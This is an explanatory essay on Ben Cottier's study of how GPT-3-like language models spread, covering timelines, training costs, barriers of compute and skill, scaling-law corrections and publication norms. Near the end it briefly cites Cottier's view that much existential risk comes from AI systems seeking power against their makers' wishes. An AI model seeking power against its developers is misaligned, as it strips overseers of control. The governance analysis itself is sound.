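# Ben Cottier's study of how GPT-3-like models spread, and its lessons for AI publication norms

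## What did Ben Cottier study, and who did he find had matched GPT-3?

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is a study of how long others took to build or obtain a model as good as GPT-3, who succeeded, and what helped or slowed them. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. The AI company OpenAI announced it in May 2020. Cottier wrote the study mostly during a fellowship at the research group Rethink Priorities and published it in December 2022 as a sequence of nine posts. He found that the AI lab DeepMind had trained a better model within seven months of GPT-3's announcement but kept it private. Outside researchers could not download a comparable model for 23 months, until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. He thought that all the developers who matched GPT-3 were well-funded companies or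 partners of such companies.

Cottier's larger question, which he raised in the introduction to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, was how transformative AI, or the means of producing it, might spread among companies, states, institutions and individuals, and how to reduce the risks. He defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

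GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on the model, describes it as more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. OpenAI withheld the weights and sold access through an API, a service that takes customers' text and returns the model's output. As Cottier explains in *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, OpenAI reviewed what customers built and capped how fast they could use the model. Someone who has the weights faces neither restriction, and can also copy the model, retrain it for any purpose and study its internals.

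Cottier thought the spread of GPT-3-like models could inform policy because diffusion, his word for the spread of AI research products between developers, affects when transformative AI arrives, who leads, by what margin, and how many others are close behind. A leading developer gains from what others publish, so transformative AI arrives sooner. Followers can keep pace at lower cost, and a crowded race may leave everyone less willing to spend time on safety. Cottier argued that the habits of 2020 to 2022 might persist until transformative AI, especially if it came within about ten years, and that the eventual systems might resemble large language models. He also recognized that transformative AI might spread differently from GPT-3-like models, because a simple extrapolation of spending put the cost of a leading system at around $1 trillion by 2032, which would make copying far harder and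 secrecy far more attractive.

GPT-3 was also a single case, and perhaps an unusual one. One reader pointed out that small companies had quickly matched DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion, one of the rival image models, had needed only about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. He guessed that if his cases did not generalise at all, the probabilities he gave for broader claims would shift by 20 percentage points on average.

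### What spreads, and by what routes

Cottier used "artifact" to mean any product of AI research that can change hands, such as a trained model, code, a dataset or an algorithmic insight. He counted an artifact as having spread when another developer had something that served roughly the same function. By this definition, a developer who builds a close equivalent of GPT-3 has acquired GPT-3, even without access to OpenAI's files.

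He studied four routes. In open publication, the makers release the artifact or permit its release. Replication means training a model from scratch that has the same architecture as an existing one and scores within 2% of it on the same benchmarks (standard tests). Incremental research means making a small change to an existing method and getting a comparable or better result. In multiple discovery, two developers reach the same result independently. This affects how much difference a decision to publish can make, though it is not strictly a way of passing anything on.

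Cottier included incremental research in this list, even though no artifact passes from one developer to another, for two reasons. A lab that can improve on GPT-3 could probably have copied it, and exact copies had become so expensive that there were hardly any to study.

The study did not cover theft, leaks or extortion. Cottier knew of no such case involving a GPT-3-like model, and two people who worked on security at the AI company Anthropic could not recall any theft of a machine learning model. That is weak evidence, because a fully successful theft would go unnoticed. Cottier relied on papers, blog posts and public code, and he acknowledged that this favoured the routes that researchers like to document. He was still 80% confident that open publication, replication and incremental research were the most common and most important routes in his cases.

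### How he worked

Cottier counted a model as GPT-3-like if it was a dense text-predicting model trained with at least 1E+23 (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and with enough data to roughly follow the known scaling laws. These are formulas that predict a model's error from its size and training data. In a dense model, the whole network works on every input, so the definition excludes designs that switch on only some parts at a time. He used compute as a proxy for ability because papers report different tests, and English tests don't fairly measure Korean or Chinese models. Compute is an imperfect proxy because developers can waste it, but it is better than size. PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model from Huawei and several partners, had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but its developers trained it with about a sixth of the compute. Cottier was 90% confident that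 it was clearly weaker than GPT-3.

To find candidates, Cottier filtered a public database of machine learning models, checked a list of recent Chinese models, and asked Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the independent research collective EleutherAI, which other replication attempts Leahy knew of. By September 1, 2022, he had 13 GPT-3-like models, including GPT-3 itself. He studied nine models closely, also including GPT-3. Seven met his definition, and the other two, PanGu-alpha and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, were attempts that fell short.

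The study took roughly 500 hours, and Cottier did most of the research between April and August 2022. He interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, of whom about 13 were AI governance researchers and 17 had experience developing large language models. Few had built the models he was studying, and he got direct information only from developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, DeepMind's Gopher and BLOOM, an open model from an international collaboration. For the other models, he relied on published papers and his own estimates, which he gave as ranges he thought 90% likely to contain the true value.

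In Rethink Priorities' *Conclusion and Bibliography for “Understanding the diffusion of large language models”*, Cottier wrote that his estimates often span a factor of ten, that he generalised from a few cases in one narrow field, and that many of his main conclusions rest on argument and intuition, with little hard evidence. He mostly did not consider anything that appeared from September 2022 onwards. The study was his first major project in AI governance, and the manager who reviewed the whole sequence was not an expert in the subject. Cottier reported medium to high confidence in his description of what had happened and why, but only low to medium confidence in his forecasts and policy advice. After publication, he amended his verdict on OPT-175B in January 2023 and, a month later, his claim that running a large model costs less in total than developing it.

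### The timeline

Developers sometimes finish training a model long before they announce it. The table lists the two dates separately for all of the 13 models except GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA-PT. Most of the training dates are Cottier's estimates, and the last column gives his judgment at the time of writing.

| Model | Developer | End of training | Public announcement | Ability compared with GPT-3 |
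|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | about May 2021 | May 2021 | Plausibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | about June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | about July 2021 | 2021 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | about July 2021 | October 2021 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
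| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with a state-backed lab (China) | about September 2021 | December 2021 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | April 2022 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | Similar |
| BLOOM | BigScience collaboration | July 2022 | July 2022 | Similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI (China) | by August 2022 | August 2022 | Probably better |

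Cottier's two headline figures measure different intervals. The seven months for Gopher run from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training, a date he took from DeepMind's documentation. The 23 months for OPT-175B run from GPT-3's publication to OPT-175B's. Meta finished training OPT-175B in January 2022, so measured the same way as Gopher's, its delay was about 20 months. The public learned of Gopher about a year and a half after GPT-3, only about five months before OPT-175B came out, so an outside observer in 2021 could not have seen that DeepMind had a technical lead over Meta.

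That observer would have thought the first rival was HyperCLOVA, which came a year after GPT-3. The evidence for its strength is thin. Cottier found little about the largest version beyond a press release, and estimates of its training compute differed by a factor of ten. He gave it a 50% chance of being at least as powerful as GPT-3.

Nine of the models appeared before OPT-175B, and Cottier classed all nine as incremental research. Gopher and PaLM were much larger than GPT-3, Jurassic-1-Jumbo used a bigger vocabulary, and several others targeted Korean or Chinese. Developers had little reason to make an exact copy when a variation would perform better, serve a different market or look more novel in a paper. None of these developers made the weights widely available, so each new model gave GPT-3-like abilities to only one more organisation.

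Meta's release of OPT-175B made open publication the main way GPT-3-like models spread. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied and could show relevant work. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (90% CI: 200 to 3,000) could qualify, more than had ever worked on building such a model. BLOOM followed two months later, and anyone with 329 gigabytes of storage could download it. Cottier contradicts himself about GLM-130B in his summary, describing the weights as available only on approval in one place and as open to all in another. When he checked in October 2022, he found an application form.

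Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3's publication, every publicly known GPT-3-like model had come from a company with a serious machine learning research effort and more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership between such a company and a university, a state body or both. EleutherAI, an independent group, had tried to build one but stopped at a much smaller model. Two of the later models fit the claim because it includes partnerships. French state agencies paid for BLOOM's training compute, and over a thousand researchers took part, but Cottier gave the leading role to Hugging Face, an AI company that had raised at least $40 million. GLM-130B came out of a university, with compute from the startup Zhipu.AI. He could find no figure for Zhipu.AI's capital, but inferred that it exceeded $10 million because the company could pay for the compute. He did not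 try to assess whether intelligence agencies had built models without announcing them.

### Did OPT-175B match GPT-3?

The 23-month figure depends on counting OPT-175B as a successful replication. Cottier compared its published scores with GPT-3's on 14 benchmarks and found OPT-175B about two percentage points lower on average, which only just met his threshold. He called the threshold somewhat arbitrary, since he had chosen it partly on intuition and partly because Meta's researchers described their model's performance as comparable to GPT-3's. The threshold was therefore based partly on the claim it was supposed to test. Elsewhere in the sequence, he wrote that he could find no clear statistical basis for Meta's claim of parity.

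The average also hides differences between tasks. *OPT* (2022), the paper by Susan Zhang and colleagues at Meta, reports that OPT-175B and GPT-3 performed similarly on most of 16 language tasks but that some tasks showed "highly erratic behavior". The evidence for BLOOM was weaker still. Cottier inferred that it trailed GPT-3 by a similar margin because it scored about the same as OPT-175B on the tasks used to test both, which he considered far from comprehensive.

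Soon after the study came out, readers objected that people who worked with these models found OPT-175B much worse than GPT-3 in practice, whatever the benchmarks showed. One reader suggested that this might be because OpenAI had kept improving the GPT-3 it sold, so users in 2022 were comparing OPT-175B with a better model than the one from 2020. Cottier rechecked the OPT-175B paper and concluded that its main comparisons probably did use the original GPT-3, so the two-point gap is probably measured against that version. But the practitioners had probably been using the later version, so some of the difference they noticed may have come from OpenAI's improvements.

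Cottier conceded anyway, replying that if he had started the project then, he probably would not have classed OPT-175B as a successful replication. On January 23, 2023, he added a note to the forum version saying that the model was "very likely to have significantly worse capability overall", and that the same was true of BLOOM. He cited no new test. For lack of time, he left the rest of the text unchanged, including the table with the 23-month figure.

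If OPT-175B does not count as a replication, 23 months is only a lower bound on the time it took to replicate GPT-3, because by the end of the study nobody else was publicly known to have done so deliberately. The date of the first downloadable model to match GPT-3 then depends on whether GLM-130B, released 26 months after GPT-3, was as good. Cottier thought it was probably better, but he had spent about two hours assessing it, and the three favourable results he relied on came from its developers, who had an incentive to select them. He was 90% confident that as of November 15, 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3's release, there was no uncontroversially better model that anyone could freely and immediately download.

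The correction therefore strengthens his claim that open access came slowly. It doesn't affect his findings about the large companies, since Gopher and PaLM don't depend on Meta's result. But it weakens his account of how access widened in 2022. OPT-175B and BLOOM are still GPT-3-like by his compute-based definition, but researchers who downloaded them got models that were as large as GPT-3 and less capable. The correction also makes OPT-175B a less reliable guide to the cost of copying GPT-3, which Cottier used it to estimate throughout the study.

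## Why did an open copy of GPT-3 take two years?

According to Cottier, few organisations could afford the computing power to train a copy, and some of those lacked engineers who could make such a large training run work. Companies with both the money and the engineers did not release their models' weights, so the cost of training alone does not explain the delay. Cottier thought the combination of high cost and withheld weights was why OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-3 worked better than those on GPT-2, an earlier model that took about a hundredth of the compute to train.

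Cottier ranked compute as the main barrier for several reasons. Every developer that succeeded needed roughly $1 million to $10 million for compute. Once OpenAI had published its paper, nobody had to find a major new algorithm. He estimated that gathering GPT-3's raw text cost between a hundredth and a tenth as much as the final training run, and that compute made up 87% (90% CI: 64 to 98%) of the combined cost of compute and salaries.

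That share was probably too high. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that research staff made up 29 to 49% of development costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B and two newer models, counting equity as well as pay. Hardware and energy still made up at least half.

Cottier acknowledged that salary costs don't measure how hard it is to hire the right people, and he ranked engineering skill as the second barrier. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that designing a model is very different from training it across many machines. A researcher at an AI safety lab said that universities struggled to hire engineers for this work, which does not suit PhD students' incentives. In the teams Cottier studied, about 40% of the core members worked on infrastructure. Only AI labs with teams of ten or more had succeeded, except possibly the BLOOM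 collaboration.

The two barriers are hard to separate in some of his cases. PanGu-alpha's developers stopped training far too early for a model of its size, and Cottier thought it about equally likely that they had run out of time, run out of money, or hit a technical fault they could not fix.

### What GPT-3 and OPT-175B cost

The dollar figures are Cottier's estimates of the price of a GPT-3 copy, based on OPT-175B. The core team consists of the people who trained the model or tested it on the main benchmarks.

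| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12M (90% CI: $5M–$33M) | $1.7M (90% CI: $1.5M–$2.3M) |
| All compute, including trial runs | $49M (90% CI: $15M–$130M) | $6M (90% CI: $4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The second row is much less certain than the first. Cottier assumed that a project uses about three times as much compute as its final run (90% CI: 2 to 5 times), based on intuition and the opinion of one researcher at an industry lab. In their 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues used a lower range of 1.2 to 4 times. Since OPT-175B was weaker than GPT-3, a copy that matched GPT-3 might have cost more than Meta spent.

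Cottier attributed most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run to better chips. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100 GPU, and Meta used its successor, the A100, which cost about the same to rent when Cottier checked. The A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second, against 125 trillion for the V100, and its larger version has two and a half times the memory. Cottier estimated that the extra speed and memory together could make the A100 up to six times more efficient.

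In a reply to a reader, Cottier added a cause he had left out of the study. Meta reported getting 47% of the theoretical peak speed out of its chips, a share known as utilization, compared with 21% for GPT-3. Multiplying the gain in peak speed by the gain in utilization gives about 5.6, which accounts for most of the fall without counting memory separately. Cottier cautioned that developers may not all measure utilization the same way.

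### How far skill can replace money

A skilled team wastes less compute, so it can train the same model on a smaller budget. Cottier expressed this in a formula:

Budget = K × Q × price × D / U

Q is the compute for the final run, and the price is what a cloud company charges per operation when the chips run at full speed. K is the overhead for trial runs and failures, so K = 2 means the whole project uses twice the compute of the final run. D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, and U is utilization.

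Renting A100s to perform GPT-3's 3.14E+23 training operations would cost about $0.82 million. Cottier then asked what a team would have to achieve to stay within a given budget.

With $1 million, it would need K = 2, utilization U = 0.5 and D = 0.3 (his assumption for a developer that owns its hardware), which give a cost of $0.98 million. Google, with PaLM, was the only developer he knew to have reached such high utilization, and he thought K = 2 would require knowing almost exactly how to succeed at the first attempt.

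A team with $10 million could afford the project if K = 5, U = 0.3 and it got the 37% discount for renting chips for a year (D = 0.63), since the cost would then be about $8.6 million. Cottier thought four people could do this if they had two years' full-time experience between them with models of a billion parameters or more. But such a team would be unlikely to have $10 million unless it worked for an AI company or found a sponsor.

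In his summary of the results, Cottier put the budget for a leading lab at $2 million (90% CI: $0.5 million to $5 million), and he was 70% confident that the picture was roughly right. He called the formula too simple, partly because utilization doesn't rise in a straight line with experience. The formula also counts wealth as skill, since D accounts for more than a factor of two of the difference between his two teams and mainly depends on who owns a data centre.

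EleutherAI's record suggests that Cottier also overestimated the skill needed. The group reached a utilization of 0.38 on its 20-billion-parameter model, and preliminary work took only a third of its compute, so its K was 1.5. With those values and the one-year rental discount, Cottier's formula gives a budget of about $2.1 million for a model of GPT-3's size. That assumes the group could have done as well on a model almost nine times larger. Stella Biderman, one of its leading contributors, told Cottier that the team had already learned from training several smaller models and "probably got a bit lucky".

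### Would a smaller model have been enough?

By the end of 2022, Cottier thought a developer could match GPT-3 with about a third of the original compute. He based this on a scaling law that DeepMind's researchers had published that March with their model Chinchilla. The formula predicts a model's error, L, from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, T:

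L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / T^0.28

The first term is error that no amount of training removes. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives an error of 2.0025. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × T, so Cottier calculated which values of N and T would give the same error with the least compute. The result was 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens, which take 1.05 × 10²³ operations.

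The constants in the formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed DeepMind's data by reading the position and colour of each point in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. They found two faults. DeepMind had rounded the constants too coarsely for print, and its fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, which DeepMind's researchers confirmed. The corrected formula is:

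L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / T^0.3658

The table repeats Cottier's calculation with each set of constants. The second and third rows are recalculations by his method, not published results.

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Saving compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as printed (Cottier's result) | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05E+23 | 3 times |
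| DeepMind's, before rounding | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 1.31E+23 | 2.4 times |
| Corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.92E+23 | 1.6 times |

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that DeepMind's general advice on dividing compute between model size and training text holds despite the correction. By training a smaller model on more text, developers could still do better than OpenAI had, but they would save much less than Cottier thought. The equivalent model is also nearly three times larger than he estimated, which makes it harder to train and more expensive to run.

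Even the corrected figure is only a rough guide, because two models with the same error can differ on particular tasks. Cottier recognized this but noted that AlexaTM, a 20-billion-parameter model close to the size he had calculated, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks.

The correction matters most for his claim that a group like EleutherAI could replicate GPT-3 by December 2022 if it collected enough text. In the post on costs, he put the compute for the group's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, at 9.3E+22 FLOP, almost as much as the 1.05E+23 he thought a GPT-3 equivalent needed. In his summary of the study, he gave 5.0E+22. The lower figure is closer to the 5.7E+22 implied by *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), which reports 150,000 training steps of about 3.15 million tokens each. With the corrected constants, a GPT-3 equivalent would have needed more than three times the compute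 of anything EleutherAI had trained, and twice the parameters.

### EleutherAI and sponsored compute

EleutherAI is the closest thing in the study to a test of whether money or skill held outsiders back. According to *EleutherAI* (2022), a history of the group, it began in July 2020 to make a public replication of GPT-3, and its early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. It paid nothing for the compute behind GPT-NeoX-20B. The group had first used chips that Google lent to researchers for free, but these were not enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, which was just starting to rent out computing power, then lent the group GPUs. In return, CoreWeave got its hardware tested and learned what future customers would need.

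Sid Black, who did most of the work on the model, told Cottier that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs, but CoreWeave's budget was limited and chips were scarce. After reading a draft of the study, Black put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40 to 50%. Cottier's own estimates were inconsistent. In one post he was 65% confident that the group could have succeeded by February 2022 with enough compute, and in another he said only that it seemed more than 20% likely.

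A commenter close to EleutherAI objected that the group could have trained a full-size model but didn't, partly by choice. If so, there was no open copy in 2021 partly because of the group's priorities, and Cottier loses one of his best examples of compute as a barrier.

The group's hardware supports Black's account. Black and colleagues trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 A100 chips, each doing 117 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, a model of GPT-3's size would have taken nearly 11 months to train, compared with about two for GPT-NeoX-20B. The group lacked the resources to test different training settings even for the smaller model, so it adapted OpenAI's published ones. It might still have been able to find more chips elsewhere if it had wanted to.

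BLOOM had larger sponsors, the French state agencies CNRS and GENCI, which gave the project about €3 million of time on a public supercomputer. Such sponsorship let academics and volunteers roughly match the leading labs of 2020, and Cottier considered it the most important help that poorly funded groups received. He thought it could turn a small developer into a serious one, but he doubted that it would decide who builds transformative AI, since groups that depend on gifts start from behind. He gave only a 10% chance that a Western state agency would put $10 million or more into an academic group's language model within five years.

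### Why image models spread faster

The quick arrival of rivals to DALL-E 2 fits this account. Training Stable Diffusion took a sixth of GPT-3's compute, and its developers used A100s, which Cottier again counted as six times more efficient than GPT-3's chips. Multiplying these two factors, he estimated that Stable Diffusion was about 36 times cheaper to train than the original GPT-3.

The gap depends heavily on the date of comparison. Meta also had A100s, so the gap between Stable Diffusion and OPT-175B would be closer to sixfold. Another commenter cited estimates of $5 million for GPT-3 and $300,000 for Stable Diffusion, about a 17-fold difference. They also pointed out that GPT-3 has the simpler design but is harder to engineer, because developers have to split such a large model across more chips. By this account, both of Cottier's barriers were lower for image models.

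### The cost of running a model

Anyone who obtains the weights of a GPT-3-like model still has to pay to run it. Cottier estimated that a server with eight A100s, rented for $240 a day, would produce about 150 million English words a day with BLOOM. OpenAI charged about $4,000 for that much text from GPT-3. Cottier guessed that 5,000 people worldwide (90% CI: 100 to 45,000) had the skill to set BLOOM up themselves. One reader thought that guess was far too low, having got a similar model with 120 billion parameters working in about five hours for $10.

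Cottier considered two large uses to find out whether running costs could be a separate barrier. Generating as much text as 1% of Twitter's traffic, as a disinformation campaign might, would cost about $160,000 a year in compute. Helping a million programmers with their code would cost about $2 million. After adjusting for other evidence, he estimated that the largest worthwhile use of a GPT-3-like model would cost $2.6 million, or 20% of the cost of developing one (90% CI: 10 to 68%).

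The percentage assumes a development cost of $13 million, more than twice Cottier's own estimate of $6 million for OPT-175B. Using the lower figure, the share would be about 43%.

On February 25, 2023, Cottier reversed the general claim. He now thought that developers of the most commercially successful language models used much more compute to run them than to create them. Facebook had reported that running models took 70% of the power capacity of its AI systems, and Google had reported that it took about three fifths of its machine learning energy use. Both figures covered all of the company's machine learning, not only language models. He also cited an industry analysis estimating that a week of running ChatGPT cost more than training it. He wrote that his estimates for the two particular uses might still be fairly accurate, but that he had greatly underestimated how widely companies would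 deploy these models.

Cottier still advised people who wanted to limit diffusion to focus on development. A developer must pay for most of a training run before it has anything to sell, but it can start running a finished model on a small scale and expand as revenue comes in. The high initial cost of development therefore keeps more organisations out, even if running the model costs more in total. The developer also has the model first and can decide whether anyone else gets it. Another of Cottier's reasons was that helping others develop models speeds up AI progress more than helping them run models. His last reason was that he thought much of the risk of an existential catastrophe came from AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes, rather than from people who misuse them.

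## How much did publicity and publication speed up other developers?

Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months (90% CI: 1 to 18 months). He ranked publicity first among the things that sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models, ahead of sponsored compute and free training software. Smaller groups gained more from the software, data and technical details that others published, though he estimated that each saved them only weeks or months.

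Cottier concluded, mainly from comparing DeepMind and Google, that attention to a result matters as much as its publication. Both companies could read the same papers. DeepMind, which was already interested in large language models, took seven months to finish Gopher, while Google, which Cottier thought was paying less attention, took about 18 months to finish PaLM. The comparison is rough because PaLM had 540 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as Gopher, and Google may have needed longer partly because it was building a larger model.

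### How GPT-3 became famous

OpenAI's researchers at first tried to avoid attention. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, quotes an OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, as saying that releasing "a really big, dull paper" had seemed the responsible course. The researchers filled the paper with graphs and analysis and gave little prominence to samples of GPT-3's writing, the easiest way to see what the model could do. OpenAI had introduced GPT-2 with a blog post but published none for GPT-3.

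OpenAI also had a product to sell. Its staff built an API around January 2020 so that colleagues could try the model, and in June the company opened a test version to customers. Shevlane found that Google searches for "GPT-3" peaked in the week of July 19 to 25, nearly two months after the paper came out. According to Cottier, searches had stayed at 1 to 2% of that peak until July 11.

Shevlane also downloaded about 63,000 tweets from July 12 to 22 that mentioned GPT-3. The rate rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours around July 20. The most popular tweets came from early users of the API, who showed GPT-3 writing working code. He cautioned that Twitter might not have given him all the relevant tweets, but the search data show the same surge.

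The timing is good evidence that demonstrations made GPT-3 famous when the paper had not, but we can infer little from it about who was paying attention. Research managers at DeepMind and Google could have understood the paper in May without reading about it on Twitter. Cottier was very uncertain whether the hype had changed any leading developer's plans.

### What insiders told Cottier

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind and the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that his colleagues had begun building larger language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019. But he said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Irving did not make clear whether the push came from inside knowledge before publication, from the paper, or from the publicity that followed.

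Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, did not think GPT-3's size and abilities had surprised leading researchers, though she found the model "impressive from an engineering point of view". She said Google had clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether it would have been a priority. Her account fits Cottier's view that Google had the means but lacked the interest, and makes it less likely that Google's researchers learned anything new from GPT-3.

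Connor Leahy of EleutherAI remembered the period differently. He told Shevlane that before GPT-3 people widely considered scaling "a very silly thing to do", and that this belief had usefully slowed progress until OpenAI dispelled it. A researcher at an AI safety lab took a middle position, telling Cottier that other labs were already training larger models every few months, but that not everyone could see that scale was the main ingredient. The researcher guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other labs toward scaling about a year early.

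### How early was GPT-3?

To quantify the speed-up, Cottier first estimated when experts, just before May 2020, would have expected a model like GPT-3 to appear. He made three estimates and averaged them, giving more weight to those he trusted more.

Cottier based one estimate on data from the research group Epoch on the training compute of notable AI models. He left out GPT-3 and extended five trend lines by eye until they reached GPT-3's compute.

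| Trend line | Predicted arrival, in months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Language models since the start of the deep learning era | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models in the recent era of very large models | 9 | 0.2 |
| All AI models since the start of the deep learning era | 33 | 0.2 |
| The largest AI models only | 22 | 0.1 |
| All AI models in the recent era of very large models | 75 | 0.1 |

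The weighted average is about 25 months. Cottier considered the data behind the 75-month figure very noisy. He left that figure out when he calculated how widely the predictions varied but kept it in the average. Without it, the average would be about 19 months.

These trend lines mostly describe typical models, while GPT-3 was the most expensive of its day. So for a second estimate, Cottier looked at models well above the trend. He noticed that many had used about ten times as much compute as the trend for their date. Meena, a chatbot that Google announced in January 2020, had used 1.1E+23 FLOP, about a third as much as GPT-3, when the trend was at about 1E+22. If a leading developer could be expected to use ten times as much compute as the trend, GPT-3 was due when the trend reached a tenth of its compute, in late July 2020, two months after OpenAI published it. Cottier thought this method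 was less rigorous but more relevant to his question.

The last estimate was the safety-lab researcher's remark, which he counted as 12 months. The weighted average of all three is:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The 11-month result depends more on the choice of method than on the 75-month outlier, whose removal lowers it to about nine months. The average trend contributes 7.5 of the 11 months, although Cottier thought the trend probably predicted a later date than experts had expected. By the method he weighted most heavily, GPT-3 was only two months early.

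His 90% range of 5 to 17 months is also too narrow. He gave each of the three estimates a margin of ten months either way, which was one standard deviation of the trend-line predictions without the outlier. In a normal distribution, that margin covers only about 68% of cases. He then combined the margins as if the errors were independent, even though two of the estimates used the same data. Cottier acknowledged that this made the range too narrow. If all three errors moved together, the same margins would give a range of 1 to 21 months.

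### From 11 months to six

Cottier estimated that GPT-3 sped up its rivals by six months. He started from the 11 months by which it arrived early, but an early model doesn't necessarily speed up its rivals by the same amount. He lowered the figure by judgment because Turc had not found GPT-3 very surprising, and because the compute trends did not fully reflect the growing interest in language models since 2018, when OpenAI released the first GPT and Google released a model called BERT. He widened the range to 1 to 18 months because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning in 2020.

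The calculation is slightly circular. Cottier used the safety-lab researcher's guess about how much GPT-3 sped up other labs to estimate when GPT-3 was due, then used that date to estimate the speed-up. The guess contributes only 2.4 of the 11 months, so the circularity has a small effect.

A bigger problem is that Cottier could not tell whether the six months came from insider knowledge, the paper or the hype. If rivals learned about GPT-3 through personal contacts, a duller or later paper would have made little difference to them. If they responded to the excitement of July 2020, OpenAI's decision to open the API mattered more than its decision to publish. Cottier suspected that news of unpublished models sometimes passes between labs. At least two developers at leading labs agreed with him in conversation, though he kept no record of what they said. A press article also seemed to describe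 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work towards it, 11 months before the company announced it.

### Would another developer have got there anyway?

Cottier thought multiple discovery, in which another lab reaches the same result on its own, played no significant part in the spread of GPT-3-like models. He estimated that without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, it would have taken six months (90% CI: 1 to 18 months) for anyone else to make the discovery. He took this number directly from his estimate of the speed-up, so the two claims are not independent evidence for each other.

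Cottier's six-month figure also fits poorly with his own timeline. DeepMind took seven months for Gopher with whatever benefit it got from GPT-3. If that benefit saved six months, DeepMind would have needed about 13 without it. Six months is therefore too short for a finished model, unless another lab would have overtaken DeepMind. It may be reasonable for the scaling laws, which Cottier included in one version of the claim. A longer gap would strengthen his case against multiple discovery.

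Some developers may have started work on similar models before GPT-3 was published. OpenAI had published its scaling laws in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, and Cottier thought that might have been just enough time for a well-prepared lab to act on them. DeepMind had also begun work on Gopher's predecessors before GPT-3 came out. But nobody announced a comparable model until HyperCLOVA, a year after GPT-3. Since a project of this kind took much less than a year, Cottier inferred that the later ones had probably started after GPT-3's publication.

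However, announcements are weak evidence of when work began, because DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year. Cottier considered whether a rival had held back a model similar to GPT-3 to publish something more original later. He thought this less than 50% likely, since no relevant paper appeared within six months of the GPT-3 paper. Gopher's delay weakens that argument too.

### The diffusion cascade

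In the summary published by Rethink Priorities, Cottier wrote that before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind lacked only the insight into how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale. They already had the engineers, data and compute. This describes Google better than DeepMind, which had started scaling up its models before GPT-3 came out.

EleutherAI's members, by contrast, knew what they wanted to build, but they had to write the software, collect the data and find the compute, which was the main barrier. Other people's published work could save them labour and reduce the number of failed attempts, but it could not supply the compute.

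Cottier called this process a diffusion cascade. One developer builds a model and keeps it closed. Others then publish tools, data, smaller models and accounts of their methods, each of which fills a gap for anyone trying to rebuild it. No single publication gives the model away, but together they make it easier to copy. He scored the contributions from 1 to 5 by how much he judged they had sped up diffusion so far:

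- **Open-source training tools: 5.** They contain much of the knowledge needed to train a large model.
- **Details from many research papers: 4.** Each developer discloses different parts of its method, so the public record gradually becomes more complete.
- **Smaller open models: 3.** They show exactly how to implement a design, but a developer normally has to train the full-size model from scratch.
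- **Open datasets: 3.** They save the work of collecting and cleaning text from the internet.

Cottier's main example was Megatron-LM, software that splits the training of a large model across many chips. The chipmaker NVIDIA released it in September 2019 with the code for an 8-billion-parameter model based on GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish or explain the software it had used to train GPT-3, so NVIDIA's researchers and their collaborators had to work out much of this themselves. In April 2021 they published the improved code and a paper on how to combine several ways of dividing the work across thousands of chips. Developers then used Megatron-LM for Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM.

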